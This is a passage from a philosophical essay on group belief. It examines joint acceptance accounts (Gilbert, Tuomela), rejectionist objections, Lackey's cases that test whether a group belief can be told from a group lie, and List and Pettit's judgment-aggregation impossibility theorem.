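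Deborah Tollefsen, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, has a different worry, that the account is circular. To do their part, members must know what it would be for them to believe something as a body, and that looks like the idea of group belief that Gilbert set out to explain. Gilbert answers that "plural subject", her name for people bound by a joint commitment, is a technical term, so her analysis does not contain the everyday idea of a group that believes. Tollefsen finds it implausible that ordinary people understand such a technical concept, even implicitly. But Joe and Karen may not need that concept, because they have to know how one person who thinks it is a lovely day would talk, and this requires only the idea of an individual's belief.

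### What members owe one another

A committee member who is party to a joint commitment to believe p must not flatly deny p when speaking as a member. The member may say "Personally, I doubt it", because this marks the opinion as their own. Outside committee business, members can usually say what they like. Some group beliefs affect members' conduct more than others. A collective belief that smoking is bad bears on whether members smoke, and a collective belief in saving energy bears on which car they buy. A collective belief that the universe began with a big bang may stop a member from doubting it in public, but has little effect on daily life.

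Members owe this conduct to one another. If Karen had agreed with Fred that the weather was miserable while Joe stood next to her, then on Gilbert's account Joe would have had the standing to rebuke her, though it might have been wise not to. Gilbert regards this standing as important evidence. A simple summative account cannot explain it, because when most people in a population merely share an opinion, none of them gains a right to complain if someone denies it.

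Joe's complaint may have another explanation, however. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who works on shared intentions, accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but traces them to general moral principles. One of these is T. M. Scanlon's principle of fidelity, which roughly requires people to do what they have deliberately led others to expect. The complaint might rest on that principle too, in which case a summativist could explain it. Gilbert needs no such principle, because she thinks the obligation comes with the joint commitment itself.

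Many people will find one consequence of her explanation hard to accept. In an example from Broncano-Berrocal, a naked king appears before a Dress Code Committee, and a fearsome guard asks whether the king's clothes are appropriate for dinner. One member calls out that of course they are, and the others nod. They have all openly gone along with the answer, and fear does not cancel a joint commitment, so the committee apparently believes that the clothes are appropriate. It is more natural to think that they are all lying. A defender of Gilbert could say that the members showed willingness only to tell the guard this, not to uphold it together as their view. But the philosophers who recommended Jane were also agreeing on what to tell someone, so this defence might also prevent Gilbert from using that example.

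Shokri doubts that rebuke has anything to do with group belief. In one example, Bahar and her nine friends used to wear dresses, but since they began spending time together they have all come to think that jeans are cooler. Shokri argues that if one of them wears a dress tomorrow, she deserves no blame unless they had decided on jeans beforehand. The others might comment on the dress, but they would not be exercising a right to rebuke her. The friends do seem to share an outlook that none of them agreed to uphold.

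A joint commitment ends only when all the parties agree to end it, unless a background understanding allows otherwise. A member can break the commitment, but it remains in force. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a construction company whose members have jointly committed to building a house. One of them, Joe, announces that he has had enough and walks off the site. The others are still bound, and can still complain about him. Applied to belief, the rule implies that if every member of a committee privately read the same new study and changed their mind, the committee would still hold its earlier belief until the members talked.

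### Members who took no part

Joe and Karen both spoke, but in most organisations only a few people have a say in the organisation's view. Gilbert explains these cases by a background commitment to accept someone else's decision. The members of a group may be jointly committed to believe, as a body, whatever their leader declares in the right setting. When the leader says that eating meat is wrong, they are all committed to that view, even those who have not heard about it. The background commitment must be open and common knowledge, but the members need not know everything it later commits them to. Voting can work in the same way, since outvoted members are bound if they were party to the procedure. The imagined Supreme Court rules also fit this pattern. If the justices have jointly committed to treating Justice Kagan's opinion as the Court's, it doesn't matter whether she believes what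 she publishes.

Tuomela thought the account was still too limited because it seemed to suit reading clubs and informal committees, whereas people typically ascribe beliefs to corporations or states. IBM may believe that its profits are lower this year than last, but it is hard to find anything an assembly-line worker has done to express willingness to believe this together with the rest of the company. Even silence expresses agreement only if the silent person had some idea that there was something to object to.

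Gilbert suggests that the board of directors holds the belief in her original sense, and that a convention makes the board's beliefs the company's. This seems to describe companies correctly, but she also explains conventions in terms of plural subjects, so someone has to be party to this one. If the workers are party to it, Tuomela's question applies again. If only the directors are, it is unclear why their arrangement should determine what the whole company believes. A worker who signs a contract and follows the company's rules has perhaps done enough to join the convention, but the account then relies on a very weak kind of willingness.

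In later work, Gilbert conceded that groups may have beliefs without meeting her conditions. She now describes joint commitment as the core notion of group belief and other uses as extensions of it. On this view, her conditions are still sufficient for group belief.

### Tuomela's positional account

Tuomela's own account starts from organisations. Tuomela (1992), in *Group beliefs*, separates normative group beliefs, which involve the group as a whole, from merely factual ones, which concern only how personal beliefs are distributed among the members. His positional account is about the normative kind, which he regards as group belief proper. Slightly simplified, it holds that a group believes p, in the relevant social and normative circumstances, if and only if it has operative members who meet these conditions:

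1. While performing the tasks of their positions and using the group's system of authority, the operative members intentionally and jointly accept p, and because of this they ought to go on accepting it.
2. They mutually believe that they have done so.
3. As a result, the other members, if they are full members and adequately informed, tend to accept p tacitly in their role as members, or at least ought to.
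4. There is a mutual belief in the group that this is so.

A "positional belief" is the view someone takes as a basis for doing their job, and Tuomela classes it as a kind of acceptance. A director may privately think it wrong to dismiss 10,000 employees but accept, as a director, that the company should do it.

This account deals more directly with IBM's assembly line. The worker need not express anything, because the third condition is met if the worker merely ought to accept the board's view. The account also makes explicit that an organisation's rules decide who can settle its view, and on what, which Gilbert leaves to a background commitment or a convention. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because it is doubtful that hundreds of thousands of employees share a mutual belief about what everyone ought to accept, unless a general assumption that staff follow the board's line is enough.

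Tollefsen finds this account circular too. As she quotes the first condition, the operative members accept p "as the view of G", and a group's view is presumably its belief. Tuomela replies that the circularity is harmless because he is stating when belief ascriptions are true, not trying to analyse the concept. He may not need this reply, since in the 1992 wording that Shokri quotes, the operative members just accept p while exercising the group's authority, which ties their acceptance to the group without mentioning its view.

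Tuomela's account has more trouble with insincere groups. He imagines a communist party in which nobody personally believes that the capitalist countries will soon perish, though all the members act in their positions as if they did. Tuomela holds that the party has this belief, but he calls it a "spurious group belief". Shokri objects that a spurious belief is a contradiction in terms. Tuomela may call the belief spurious just because the members don't personally hold it, but the positional account doesn't require them to, so it is not clear why that should make the belief spurious.

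### Passengers, traders and mobs

Both accounts require people to do something together, or at least to have authorised others to act for them. Train passengers who believe they are going to London have done neither. Gilbert can explain a slightly different case, in which six strangers are sitting in a compartment when one complains that it is too stuffy and the others agree. Gilbert and Pilchman think that the six now collectively believe that the compartment is stuffy, and that their joint commitment has briefly made them a group. But they already believed that the train was going to London before anyone spoke, and we can just as easily ascribe that belief to the passengers in the other carriages, who have never met them.

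Markets are even less like Gilbert's groups. The traders whose prices suggest that Elon Musk will buy Twitter are mostly strangers, and each share one of them buys is one another was willing to sell. A trader who bets against the takeover breaks no commitment to the others. A mob is a less clear counterexample. Its members openly chant together that their victim deserves punishment, and someone who shouted that the victim was innocent might well be rebuked. But in a large crowd, many people cannot see or hear most of the others, and some have probably just joined in.

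Structured groups also pose a difficulty for the account. The board whose directors all secretly find the chief executive obnoxious has offices and procedures, but Broncano-Berrocal points out that the directors can hardly have jointly committed themselves to this opinion without discussing it. Gilbert must therefore say that the board does not think the chief executive is obnoxious. The same reasoning supports the verdict she wants about the Zuni, who had never told one another what they believed about the north.

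Andersen (2017) asks whether scientific communities, as distinct from the research teams within them, have collective beliefs in Gilbert's sense, and how far such beliefs could slow scientific change. If a whole field were jointly committed to a theory, a scientist who rejected it in print would be letting colleagues down as well as disagreeing with them, which might discourage dissent. But a joint commitment may be harder to form across a large field, where most scientists never meet, than in a research team, whose members talk to one another.

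Gilbert can treat the passengers' belief as an extension of her core notion, but she would then need to say what the two have in common. Tuomela already has the category of shared we-belief, in which each member believes p and believes that the others do, and there is mutual belief about this. The passengers probably qualify, since most people on a London train assume that everyone else knows where it is going. But shared we-belief is close to common-knowledge summativism, and Tuomela does not count it as group belief proper. The category also would not cover the market, because the traders need not agree about whether Musk will buy Twitter.

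## Whether a jointly accepted view is a belief

The example of train passengers who have agreed on nothing shows at most that joint acceptance is not necessary for group belief. Rejectionism, the view that groups can accept propositions but cannot believe them, is a more serious challenge to Gilbert. Its main proponents are the philosophers K. Brad Wray, Anthonie Meijers and Raul Hakli. On their view, people who say that a committee believes something are either mistaken or speaking loosely about what it accepts.

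### The rejectionist argument

Broncano-Berrocal gives the general form of the argument, which is roughly this:

1. Having a certain feature is what makes an attitude a belief.
2. Individuals' beliefs have this feature.
3. On Gilbert's account, group beliefs lack it.
4. So the attitudes that Gilbert describes are not beliefs.

The feature of belief that rejectionists cite most often is that it is involuntary. As de Ridder (2022) explains in *Group belief reconceived*, Hakli's claim concerns only direct control, since someone can still come to believe that a door is open by opening it and looking. Joint acceptance seems different, because people can bring it about just by choosing to speak. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, discusses an example of Gilbert's in which Mark speaks forcefully in favour of defensive war. Roz thinks that no country may ever take up arms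 against another, but she decides not to argue and says "Yes, indeed". Gilbert holds that Roz and Mark now collectively believe that a defensive war is justifiable, even if Mark was also saying the opposite of what he thought.

Another version of the argument concerns evidence. Meijers, who wrote on the subject in ProtoSociology's *Understanding the Social* (2002), argues that a group, unlike an individual with a belief, can adopt or drop a view for reasons unrelated to the evidence without being open to criticism.

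Belief also aims at truth, in that to believe something is to take it to be true. Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that groups adopt the views Gilbert describes as means to their goals. If these views were beliefs, groups would often look irrational, because they would keep changing their beliefs for irrelevant reasons. Changing what one accepts when one's goals change is not irrational. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (2008) also attributes to Wray the point that acceptance is all or nothing, whereas people can be more or less confident of what they believe. Nobody can believe a known contradiction, but the members of a group could jointly commit themselves to a proposition they all know to be one, perhaps for the sake of argument.

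Even if every premise is true, the conclusion applies only to accounts like Gilbert's. To show that no group believes anything, rejectionists would need a version of the third premise for each rival account. They would struggle to find one for summative accounts such as Faria's, which require members to hold the belief themselves.

Hakli offers an argument meant to cover groups in general. As Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022) present it in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, beliefs typically form automatically, as when someone sees a page in front of them, whereas a jury has to deliberate and agree. They object that individuals also deliberate, for example when they draw inferences or weigh what others tell them. Groups can also know things they have never discussed. If the FBI knows that China has stopped stockpiling weapons, it presumably knows that China used to stockpile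 them, though nobody at the FBI had to agree on this. These objections weaken Hakli's argument, but they don't help Gilbert much, because a view that nobody has agreed on isn't a joint commitment.

### Gilbert's replies

Gilbert accepts that belief is involuntary, but denies that her account makes group belief voluntary in the relevant sense. Roz and Mark each choose to take part in a joint commitment, but the believer is the plural subject they form together, and it does not follow from their choices that this subject chose its belief. She likewise holds that Roz's wish to avoid an argument is a cause of the group's view, but not the group's reason for holding it.

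Gilbert supports this with an example, which Townsend quotes. An alliance of three states believes that bombing a country will achieve the alliance's goal. Each state now wants the bombing to stop, for its own reasons. At a meeting, one delegate asks whether bombing will really work. Another answers that, given the people they are up against, it is just as likely to have the opposite effect, and the others eagerly agree. Gilbert says the alliance has given up its belief because of what its enemy is like, although the delegates acted for other reasons.

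The example makes it plausible that a group's reasons can differ from its members' motives, but it is less helpful on whether a group can choose its view. A group seems able to do so if it can put any proposition to its members and adopt it by agreement. Gilbert has replied that this takes two steps, since the group must first form a desire or intention to believe the proposition and then commit to it. De Ridder answers, I think correctly, that a group that takes both steps has still chosen its view.

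Gilbert's second reply is that individual beliefs may also lack some of the features rejectionists cite. Pragmatists about belief, for example, hold that practical benefits can be good reasons to believe something. On this view, a patient might have a good reason to believe that she will recover if confidence would help her recover. If pragmatists are right, Meijers has not found a difference between individuals and groups. But the patient may still be unable to form the belief, however good her reason, so this reply does not remove the difference in control. De Ridder adds that finding a few voluntary individual beliefs would not be enough, because the worry is that joint commitments are always voluntary.

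The third reply, in Gilbert's *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), is about method. She argues that an account of belief should cover everything people call belief without question, unless there is a good reason to leave something out. Since people ascribe beliefs to groups without question, philosophers should not work out what belief is by studying only individuals and then exclude groups for failing to match. If group beliefs are voluntary, then a belief need not be involuntary. Gilbert and Pilchman compare this approach to Plato's *Republic*, which investigates justice in a city and in a person separately, on the assumption that the two have something in common.

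Rejectionists can accept this principle and say that they have a good reason, since the attitudes Gilbert describes lack features of belief and have the features philosophers had already used to distinguish acceptance from belief. These attitudes are chosen, aim at success and respond to practical considerations. A defender of Gilbert could say that only individual humans are unable to believe at will, and that groups might be able to, as aliens or God might. De Ridder objects that this assumes what is in dispute unless someone explains why groups should be different.

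Gilbert and Pilchman say that the debate has reached something of a stalemate. But Gilbert's principle that an account of belief has to fit what people ordinarily say about groups is awkward for her, because people also say that companies lie.

### Telling a belief from a lie

Lackey argues that an adequate account of group belief must distinguish a group that sincerely asserts what it believes from a group that lies. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (Schwengerer 2022) gives the definition of lying that Lackey uses: A lies to B if and only if A states p to B, believes that p is false, and intends, in stating p, to be deceptive to B about whether p.

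In Lackey's main case, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris know of massive evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer and heart disease, and they all believe it. Because of the money at stake, they jointly agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company publishes this in all its advertising. In Lackey's version for Oxford University Press, the company also defends the claim against objections.

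The directors satisfy Gilbert's conditions, so on her account the company believes that smoking is not harmful. The company is then asserting what it believes and has not lied, which is very hard to accept. Her account would also allow any group to avoid lying by jointly accepting whatever it was about to say. On Lackey's own account, the company believes that smoking is harmful, because the directors do.

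Lackey also discusses BP's clean-up after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In her version, the executives jointly accept that the chemicals they are spraying are safe, without caring whether this is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this indifference to the truth bullshit and distinguished it from lying. Gilbert's account again implies that the company believes what it says.

Gilbert could call the tobacco directors' public claim a lie if they had first committed themselves to the view that smoking is harmful and then also agreed to spread the opposite. But the case does not require that earlier commitment, and on Gilbert's account the directors' private agreement does not amount to one. This reply does not help with the BP case, because the executives had no earlier view.

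Broncano-Berrocal applies the test to the Dress Code Committee that tells a fearsome guard that the naked king's clothes are appropriate. He takes this to be a clear case of a group lie, so the committee should count as believing that the clothes are not appropriate. The committee may not be deceiving anyone, since the guard can see the king too. But the case is useful because the members clearly haven't misjudged the evidence.

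Schwengerer accepts that Philip Morris does not lie, and says we disapprove of the company because it has formed a belief badly. If the studies are part of the company's evidence, its belief conflicts with that evidence. If only the individual directors have the evidence, and the company has jointly accepted that the studies are unreliable, the company lacks evidence that it ought to have. Schwengerer compares the company to a physicist who protects a pet theory by avoiding every talk and article that might count against it. On this view, groups can still lie, but only if they jointly accept one thing and assert another.

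The comparison is not quite right, because the tobacco directors, unlike the physicist, are not fooling themselves. Schwengerer's view also makes lying depend on a formality. Suppose two tobacco boards know the same facts and approve the same advertisements, but only one jointly accepted that smoking is harmful before agreeing to deny it. On this view, only that board's company lied, so a company could avoid lying by never jointly accepting what it plans to deny.

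In the 2020 discussion hosted by the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society, Bill Wringe suggested looking at the company's other behaviour. It sought out evidence that would muddy the question and lobbied the American Medical Association, which made sense only if smoking was harmful. Wringe proposed that joint acceptance counts as belief unless the group also behaves in ways best explained by its believing the opposite. Lackey replied that really good liars behave just like believers, and that sincere believers sometimes fail to act on their beliefs. She believes that scuba diving is safe and lets her daughter take lessons, but is sometimes too afraid to dive herself. Behaviour is therefore imperfect evidence of belief. But most companies that hide what they know from the public will still act on it somewhere, for instance in what they tell their lawyers, so Wringe's proposal would correctly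 deny that they believe their public statements in many real cases.

Liam Kofi Bright, Lackey's respondent at the same event, doubts that we should focus on sincerity. He imagines a group whose reasoning is set up to produce bad conclusions, and supposes that the trickster Anansi makes the group sincerely believe them. Bright thinks this makes little moral difference, because the reasoning is as bad as before and is what regulators should try to improve. Kian Mintz-Woo objected that what wrongdoers believed often does matter, as in criminal law. Bright may be right that regulators shouldn't rely on a test of sincerity, but Gilbert's account still gives the wrong answer about whether Philip Morris lied.

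*On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska 2023) uses Lackey's concern with blame against Lackey's own views. In the paper's example, a reporter asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its opioid pill is safe when someone crushes the coating. The spokesperson doesn't know what the board thinks, so she guesses that it is safe and says so. The directors believe the pill is dangerous because of confidential tests, but they don't hear about her statement until later. On Lackey's view, the company has asserted something it does not believe. But a lie also requires an intention to deceive, and on many accounts of group intention the company had none, because no director intended to deceive anyone.

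Now suppose that one executive deliberately kept the spokesperson and the board ignorant so that nobody could accuse the company of such an intention. Careful planning would then let the company escape the charge of lying, and Lackey objected to joint acceptance because it allowed the same kind of escape. Lackey could reply that a group can intend something that its members do not. However, she allows this only where a person could authorise someone else to act on their behalf, and nobody can authorise another person to intend something for them. Hyska has found a gap in Lackey's treatment of group lies, but it concerns intention, so it does not help Gilbert with the tobacco case.

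### Views formed in a hurry

Lackey also objects that joint acceptance makes a group's beliefs depend too much on circumstances. Pettigrew illustrates this with a group that has to say which horse will win before a race starts. The members all have the same evidence, but a substantial majority thinks Cisco is most likely to win, followed by Jasper, and that Whiskey has little chance. The minority also puts Jasper second, but thinks Whiskey is most likely to win and Cisco has little chance. There is no time to argue, so they all agree to accept that Jasper will win. With more time, the majority would have persuaded the minority to accept that Cisco will win. On Gilbert's account, the group believes that Jasper will win, but if the race had started later, it would have believed that Cisco would win.

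Pettigrew replies that individual beliefs can also depend on time. Someone who has to judge a job candidate quickly may be swayed by bias and come to believe that the candidate is incompetent, when a longer look at the record would have led to the opposite belief. This is a good reply to the claim that beliefs can't depend on time. But the hurried employer does think that the candidate is incompetent, whereas nobody in the group thinks that Jasper is the most likely winner.

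There could be a good reason to name Jasper. Suppose six members out of ten give Cisco a probability of 0.5, Jasper 0.4 and Whiskey 0.1, while the other four give Whiskey 0.5, Jasper 0.4 and Cisco 0.1. The averages are 0.40 for Jasper, 0.34 for Cisco and 0.26 for Whiskey. A group that picked Jasper by averaging would be responding to its members' assessments of the evidence. In the original case, the members pick Jasper only because they can all agree on it. Their reason for choosing Jasper makes the choice look unlike belief, and the shortage of time matters only because it gave them that reason.

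### Adding a connection to truth

De Ridder accepts Lackey's test and also accepts that belief is involuntary, so he amends Gilbert's account to fit both. He first considers requiring all the operative members to believe p themselves. This would deal with the tobacco directors, but it would make members' belief a necessary condition, which Gilbert wanted to avoid. He therefore attaches the condition to the way the group reaches its view. On his amended account, a group believes p if and only if:

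1. its operative members are jointly committed to believe p as a body; and
2. they individually believe that the procedure they use to form this commitment is reliable, meaning that it is likely to lead to true results.

The members need not have thought about the procedure, as long as they would call it reliable if asked and have no reason to think otherwise. What counts as the procedure depends on the participants, the method and the topic. Its reliability depends on both the quality of the information and how the group combines it. Members who generally trust voting would not meet the condition if they voted after everyone had drunk too much at dinner. The procedure may in fact be bad, provided the members trust it. De Ridder needs to allow this because Lackey had argued that requiring any connection with truth would rule out beliefs based on wishful thinking or bias.

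The tobacco directors adopted their position for financial reasons, and they know that this is not a way to find out whether smoking is harmful. They therefore fail the second condition, so the company does not believe what it says. The BP executives also fail this condition.

De Ridder also considers a harder version of the tobacco case. The directors have excellent evidence that smoking increases the risk of heart disease and want to hide it. They agree to form the company's view by deferring to a respected academic who doubts the link and whom they consider generally reliable. De Ridder says that whether the company believes the academic's view depends on how reliable the directors think he is on this question. If they think he is wrong about smoking, they do not regard deferring to him as reliable here, and the company does not have the belief. If they think he must know something they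 don't, the company does believe what he says, despite their original plan.

In my view, though, the amendment deals with only half of the original case. It implies that Philip Morris does not believe that smoking is safe, but on Lackey's definition the company lies only if it believes that its statement is false, and the directors have not jointly committed themselves to that either. De Ridder can call the statement insincere, but to call it a lie, he would have to say that stating something without believing it is enough. That would remove the difference between Philip Morris's lie and BP's indifference.

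De Ridder argues that group belief on his account is involuntary because the members can't choose to believe that a procedure is reliable. This is not quite enough by itself, since deciding to swim on a fine day is voluntary even though the swimmer can't choose the weather. His better point is that once the group has gone through a procedure it trusts, it can't decide to believe something other than the result. The group may be able to choose a procedure whose result it can foresee, but individuals have this kind of indirect control too. Someone who knows that reading Jonathan Safran Foer's *Eating Animals* would convince them that eating animals is wrong can decide whether to read it.

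The amendment makes divergence cases much rarer. A member who thinks the procedure is reliable is under rational pressure to believe its result, as a layperson usually should believe an expert. A dissenter can hold out if, for example, she thinks her colleagues misunderstood her on this occasion. Usually, though, the members will come to believe what the group believes. De Ridder says this still differs from summativism, because the members believe p as a result of the group's belief, not the other way round. But he accepts that group belief is rarer than Gilbert's supporters have thought. A hiring committee that settles on everyone's second choice believes she is the best candidate only if its members think voting reliably identifies the best candidate.

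Townsend had earlier proposed changing Gilbert's account so that members commit themselves to p as true, rather than to having a belief. People can want to have a belief for many reasons, including profit. Townsend draws on the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's idea that people form beliefs by settling questions for themselves. A tobacco board that has considered only whether it would be profitable to believe that smoking is safe has not settled whether smoking is safe. Roz and Mark have not settled anything about war either, so Townsend suspects that they have no collective belief.

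He thinks the three allied states do, because their delegates discussed whether the bombing would work. But the delegates wanted a particular answer before they began, and tobacco directors could hold a similar discussion about weaknesses in the cancer studies. De Ridder's condition handles such a staged discussion better, because the directors would know it was not a reliable way to reach the truth.

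### Beliefs relative to the group

Shokri's account (2025) also makes group belief depend on what members believe, but they need only believe that, given certain group-based considerations, p. A group believes p if and only if a sufficient majority of its members believe this and are mutually aware that they do. On this account, people's beliefs often include an unstated condition. Someone may think that a new Honda CR-V is the best car to buy but choose an old Civic because the Civic is the best option given what they can afford. Similarly, each of the ten friends who settle on Banff may believe that it is not the best place to camp, but that it is the best place given the group's considerations. On Shokri's account, the group believes that Banff is best. By contrast, two chess players who use a captured black queen as a second white one have agreed to treat the piece as white, but neither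 believes that it is. Shokri argues that Gilbert and Tuomela can't distinguish this kind of pretence from belief.

The account seems at first to give the right result in the tobacco case. The directors think that smoking is harmful, and nothing about their company makes it less so, so they don't believe that smoking is safe given the company's considerations. If they also believe that smoking is harmful given what the company knows, and are mutually aware that they believe this, then the company believes that smoking is harmful, and its advertisements are lies even on Lackey's strict definition.

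But this depends on what counts as a group-based consideration. Shokri includes evidence and discussion, but also rules, power relations and members' expectations of one another. To defend cases like the horse race, Shokri also counts a shortage of time as a practical reason that supports a group's belief. If a shortage of time can support the belief that Jasper will win, it is hard to see why the threat of financial ruin can't support the belief that smoking is safe. The directors could sincerely say that smoking is safe "given the company's position", meaning that the company has to treat it as safe.

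Shokri could avoid this by allowing only considerations that bear on whether p is true. The tobacco company would then not believe its advertisements, because what its directors will put up with has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. But the hurried group would not believe that Jasper will win either. The friends could still believe that Banff is the best place to camp, because the best place for a group depends partly on what its members will put up with.

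## Group beliefs computed from members' other beliefs

On Shokri's account, the ten friends believe that Banff is the best place to camp because each of them believes something closely related. A group's view can also follow from its members' beliefs about quite different questions, in which case it may not match any member's view of the question itself.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give the example of a company that belongs to its employees. They have to decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and they could bear the loss of pay. Suppose there are three employees, who judge as follows:

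| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each employee's views are consistent. If they vote only on the sacrifice, they reject it unanimously. If they vote on the three premises and let the conclusion follow, each premise passes two to one, and the company makes a sacrifice that no employee supports. If they vote on all four questions, the company accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, which no employee does.

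In the discursive dilemma, a group can either let the majority decide every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed the problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. One judge accepts only that there was a contract, another accepts only that there was a breach, and the third accepts both. Each premise has a two-to-one majority, but only the third judge thinks the defendant is liable. If the court voted on the premises, it would find the defendant liable and one judge would agree, so the case doesn't threaten correlativism. In the employees' case, the third premise means that no employee accepts the conclusion.

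The same problem can arise when a group votes on issues at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces tax cuts in January and higher defence spending in June, each after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Most members may oppose these spending cuts, even though the party's earlier commitments seem to require them.

### The impossibility theorem

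List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem is about yes-or-no judgments. It assumes a group of at least two people and an agenda that includes two independent propositions, p and q, as well as "p and q" and its negation. A set of judgments is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. It is consistent if it never contains both, and deductively closed if it contains everything on the agenda that follows from its other members.

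An aggregation rule takes each person's set of judgments and produces a set for the group. According to the theorem, no rule meets all of these conditions:

1. Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
2. Rational output: the group's set is also complete, consistent and deductively closed.
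3. Anonymity: if members swap their sets of judgments with one another, the result stays the same.
4. Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

Suppose a group has three members. Lena accepts both p and q, Omar accepts p and rejects q, and Ruth accepts q and rejects p. Omar and Ruth therefore both accept "not both p and q", so p, q and "not both p and q" have two supporters each. Systematicity and anonymity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members support it, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them.

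Suppose the group accepts p, q and "not both p and q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept "p and q", which contradicts the third proposition. Suppose instead that it accepts none of the three. By completeness, it must then accept the negation of p and also "p and q". Since p follows from "p and q", closure requires the group to accept p, which contradicts the negation of p.

The proof extends to larger groups. If the number of members is odd, we can add pairs of people to the original three, with one person in each pair accepting both p and q and the other rejecting both. The three propositions will still have equal support. If the number is even, we can arrange a tie between "p and q" and its negation, so the group has to accept both or neither. The theorem therefore also rules out a two-thirds rule, or any other rule that treats members and propositions equally.

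### Ways out

Many groups reach consistent views, so they must break at least one of the conditions. Some may never face the full range of disagreements that universal domain allows. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so majority voting gives the group that person's judgments. The three employees cannot form such a line, because each of them is alone in rejecting one premise and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

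A group can also give up anonymity by letting one person's judgments count as its own. List and Pettit think many companies do something like this when they let the directors keep the company's views coherent unless the shareholders revolt.

A group can also give up completeness. Suppose it votes on k questions and adopts an answer only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members give it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then disagree with any one adopted answer, so even if different people disagree with each answer, at least one member agrees with them all. Because that member is consistent, the group's answers are too. The employees have four questions, so they would need more than three quarters of the members to agree, which in a group of three means everyone. They would reject the sacrifice and have no view on the danger, the guard or the loss of pay. A group that often needs this much agreement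 will struggle to get anything done.

List and Pettit also consider letting the group hold inconsistent judgments or ignore what follows from its judgments, but they think such judgments could hardly guide action.

A summativist can accept all the workable solutions so far. Whether the group follows its middle member, a person in authority or a very large majority, at least one member holds each of the group's beliefs. Premise-based aggregation, which violates systematicity, does not guarantee this. The group votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows from the results, even if every member rejects the conclusion.

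List and Pettit point out that nothing marks some propositions as premises and others as conclusions. An employee might find it obvious that the sacrifice is a bad idea and infer that one of the premises must be false. How a group divides up its premises can also change the result. Suppose the employees combine the questions about the danger and the guard into one question, whether the guard would protect them from a serious danger. Only the third employee says yes, so this premise loses by two votes to one and the company keeps the pay rise, even though nobody has changed their mind.

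### Safety testers and tobacco directors

A good procedure for reaching a group's view may not be a good account of what group belief is. Brown (2023), in *Group belief and direction of fit*, doubts that List and Pettit think a majority for each premise is sufficient for group belief, since they also explain group belief in functionalist and interpretationist terms. But Lackey treats premise-based aggregation as a rival to her own account, and in Pettigrew's rough paraphrase it says that a group believes p if and only if there are some premises such that:

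1. It is common knowledge among the operative members that p is true if and only if all the premises are true.
2. Each operative member believes p if and only if they believe all the premises.
3. For each premise, most of the operative members believe it.

This definition must at least be amended to specify which premises count, presumably the ones on which the group bases its view. If any suitable premises will do, the company in the pay case believes that it should make the sacrifice, because most of its employees believe each of the three premises. But it also believes that it should not make the sacrifice, because that conclusion can serve as its own single premise, and everyone believes it.

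Pettigrew describes a case in which the account seems to give the right answer. A factory employs 100 people to check the safety of its pencil sharpeners. They all watch the machinery perform the same 100 tests on a batch, and all agree that the batch is safe if and only if it passes every test. The first tester believes the batch passed every test except the first, the second believes it passed every test except the second, and so on. No tester believes the batch is safe, but for each test, 99 of the 100 believe the batch passed. Pettigrew thinks the group believes the batch is safe.

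If each tester had looked away during one test, the others' observations would supply the missing result, and nobody would have any reason to disagree with the group. The verdict is also more plausible if the factory has a way of combining the results for each test. If it only asked each tester whether the batch was safe, none of them would confirm that it was, and the factory would probably hold the batch back. It would then be strange to say that the testers as a group believed it was safe.

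In other cases, it seems right to look only at members' beliefs about the conclusion. To find out whether Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil, we don't need to know why individual Russians thought so. Pettigrew suggests that the right approach depends on what we want to know. We want to know how common the view of Rasputin was for its own sake, whereas the testers' views about the batch interest us mainly as evidence of what they think about the individual tests.

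The account also faces a difficulty when more than one set of premises supports the conclusion. One could extend it to say that a group believes p if most members believe all the premises in one set, or most believe all the premises in another. But in Pettigrew's divided scientific community, no majority believes either half's reasons for theory one, so the extended account implies that the community does not believe the theory, although every scientist in it does.

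Lackey objects to the premise-based account with the example of another tobacco company. As Pettigrew presents the case, the company's three directors know that smoking is safe if and only if it does not cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each director believes that smoking causes a different one of these diseases and not the other two, so all three believe that it is unsafe. But for each disease, two of the three believe that smoking doesn't cause it, so on the premise-based account the company believes that smoking is safe. Lackey concludes that the account fails her test of distinguishing beliefs from lies, because the company would be lying if it said that smoking is safe.

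Pettigrew suspects that people's reactions to this case are strongly influenced by what they know about real tobacco companies, and so replaces the directors with the scientific committee of a public health organisation. Because the stakes are high, each member believes that smoking doesn't cause a given disease only if they are more than 95 per cent confident of it. Because of misleading evidence, one member assigns a probability of 0.99 to smoking not causing lung cancer, 0.99 to it not causing heart disease, and 0.93 to it not causing emphysema. The other two members assign the same three probabilities, but each assigns 0.93 to a different disease. The claim that smoking causes none of the diseases can't be more probable than the least probable of its parts, so no member gives it more than 0.93, and none of them believes that smoking is safe.

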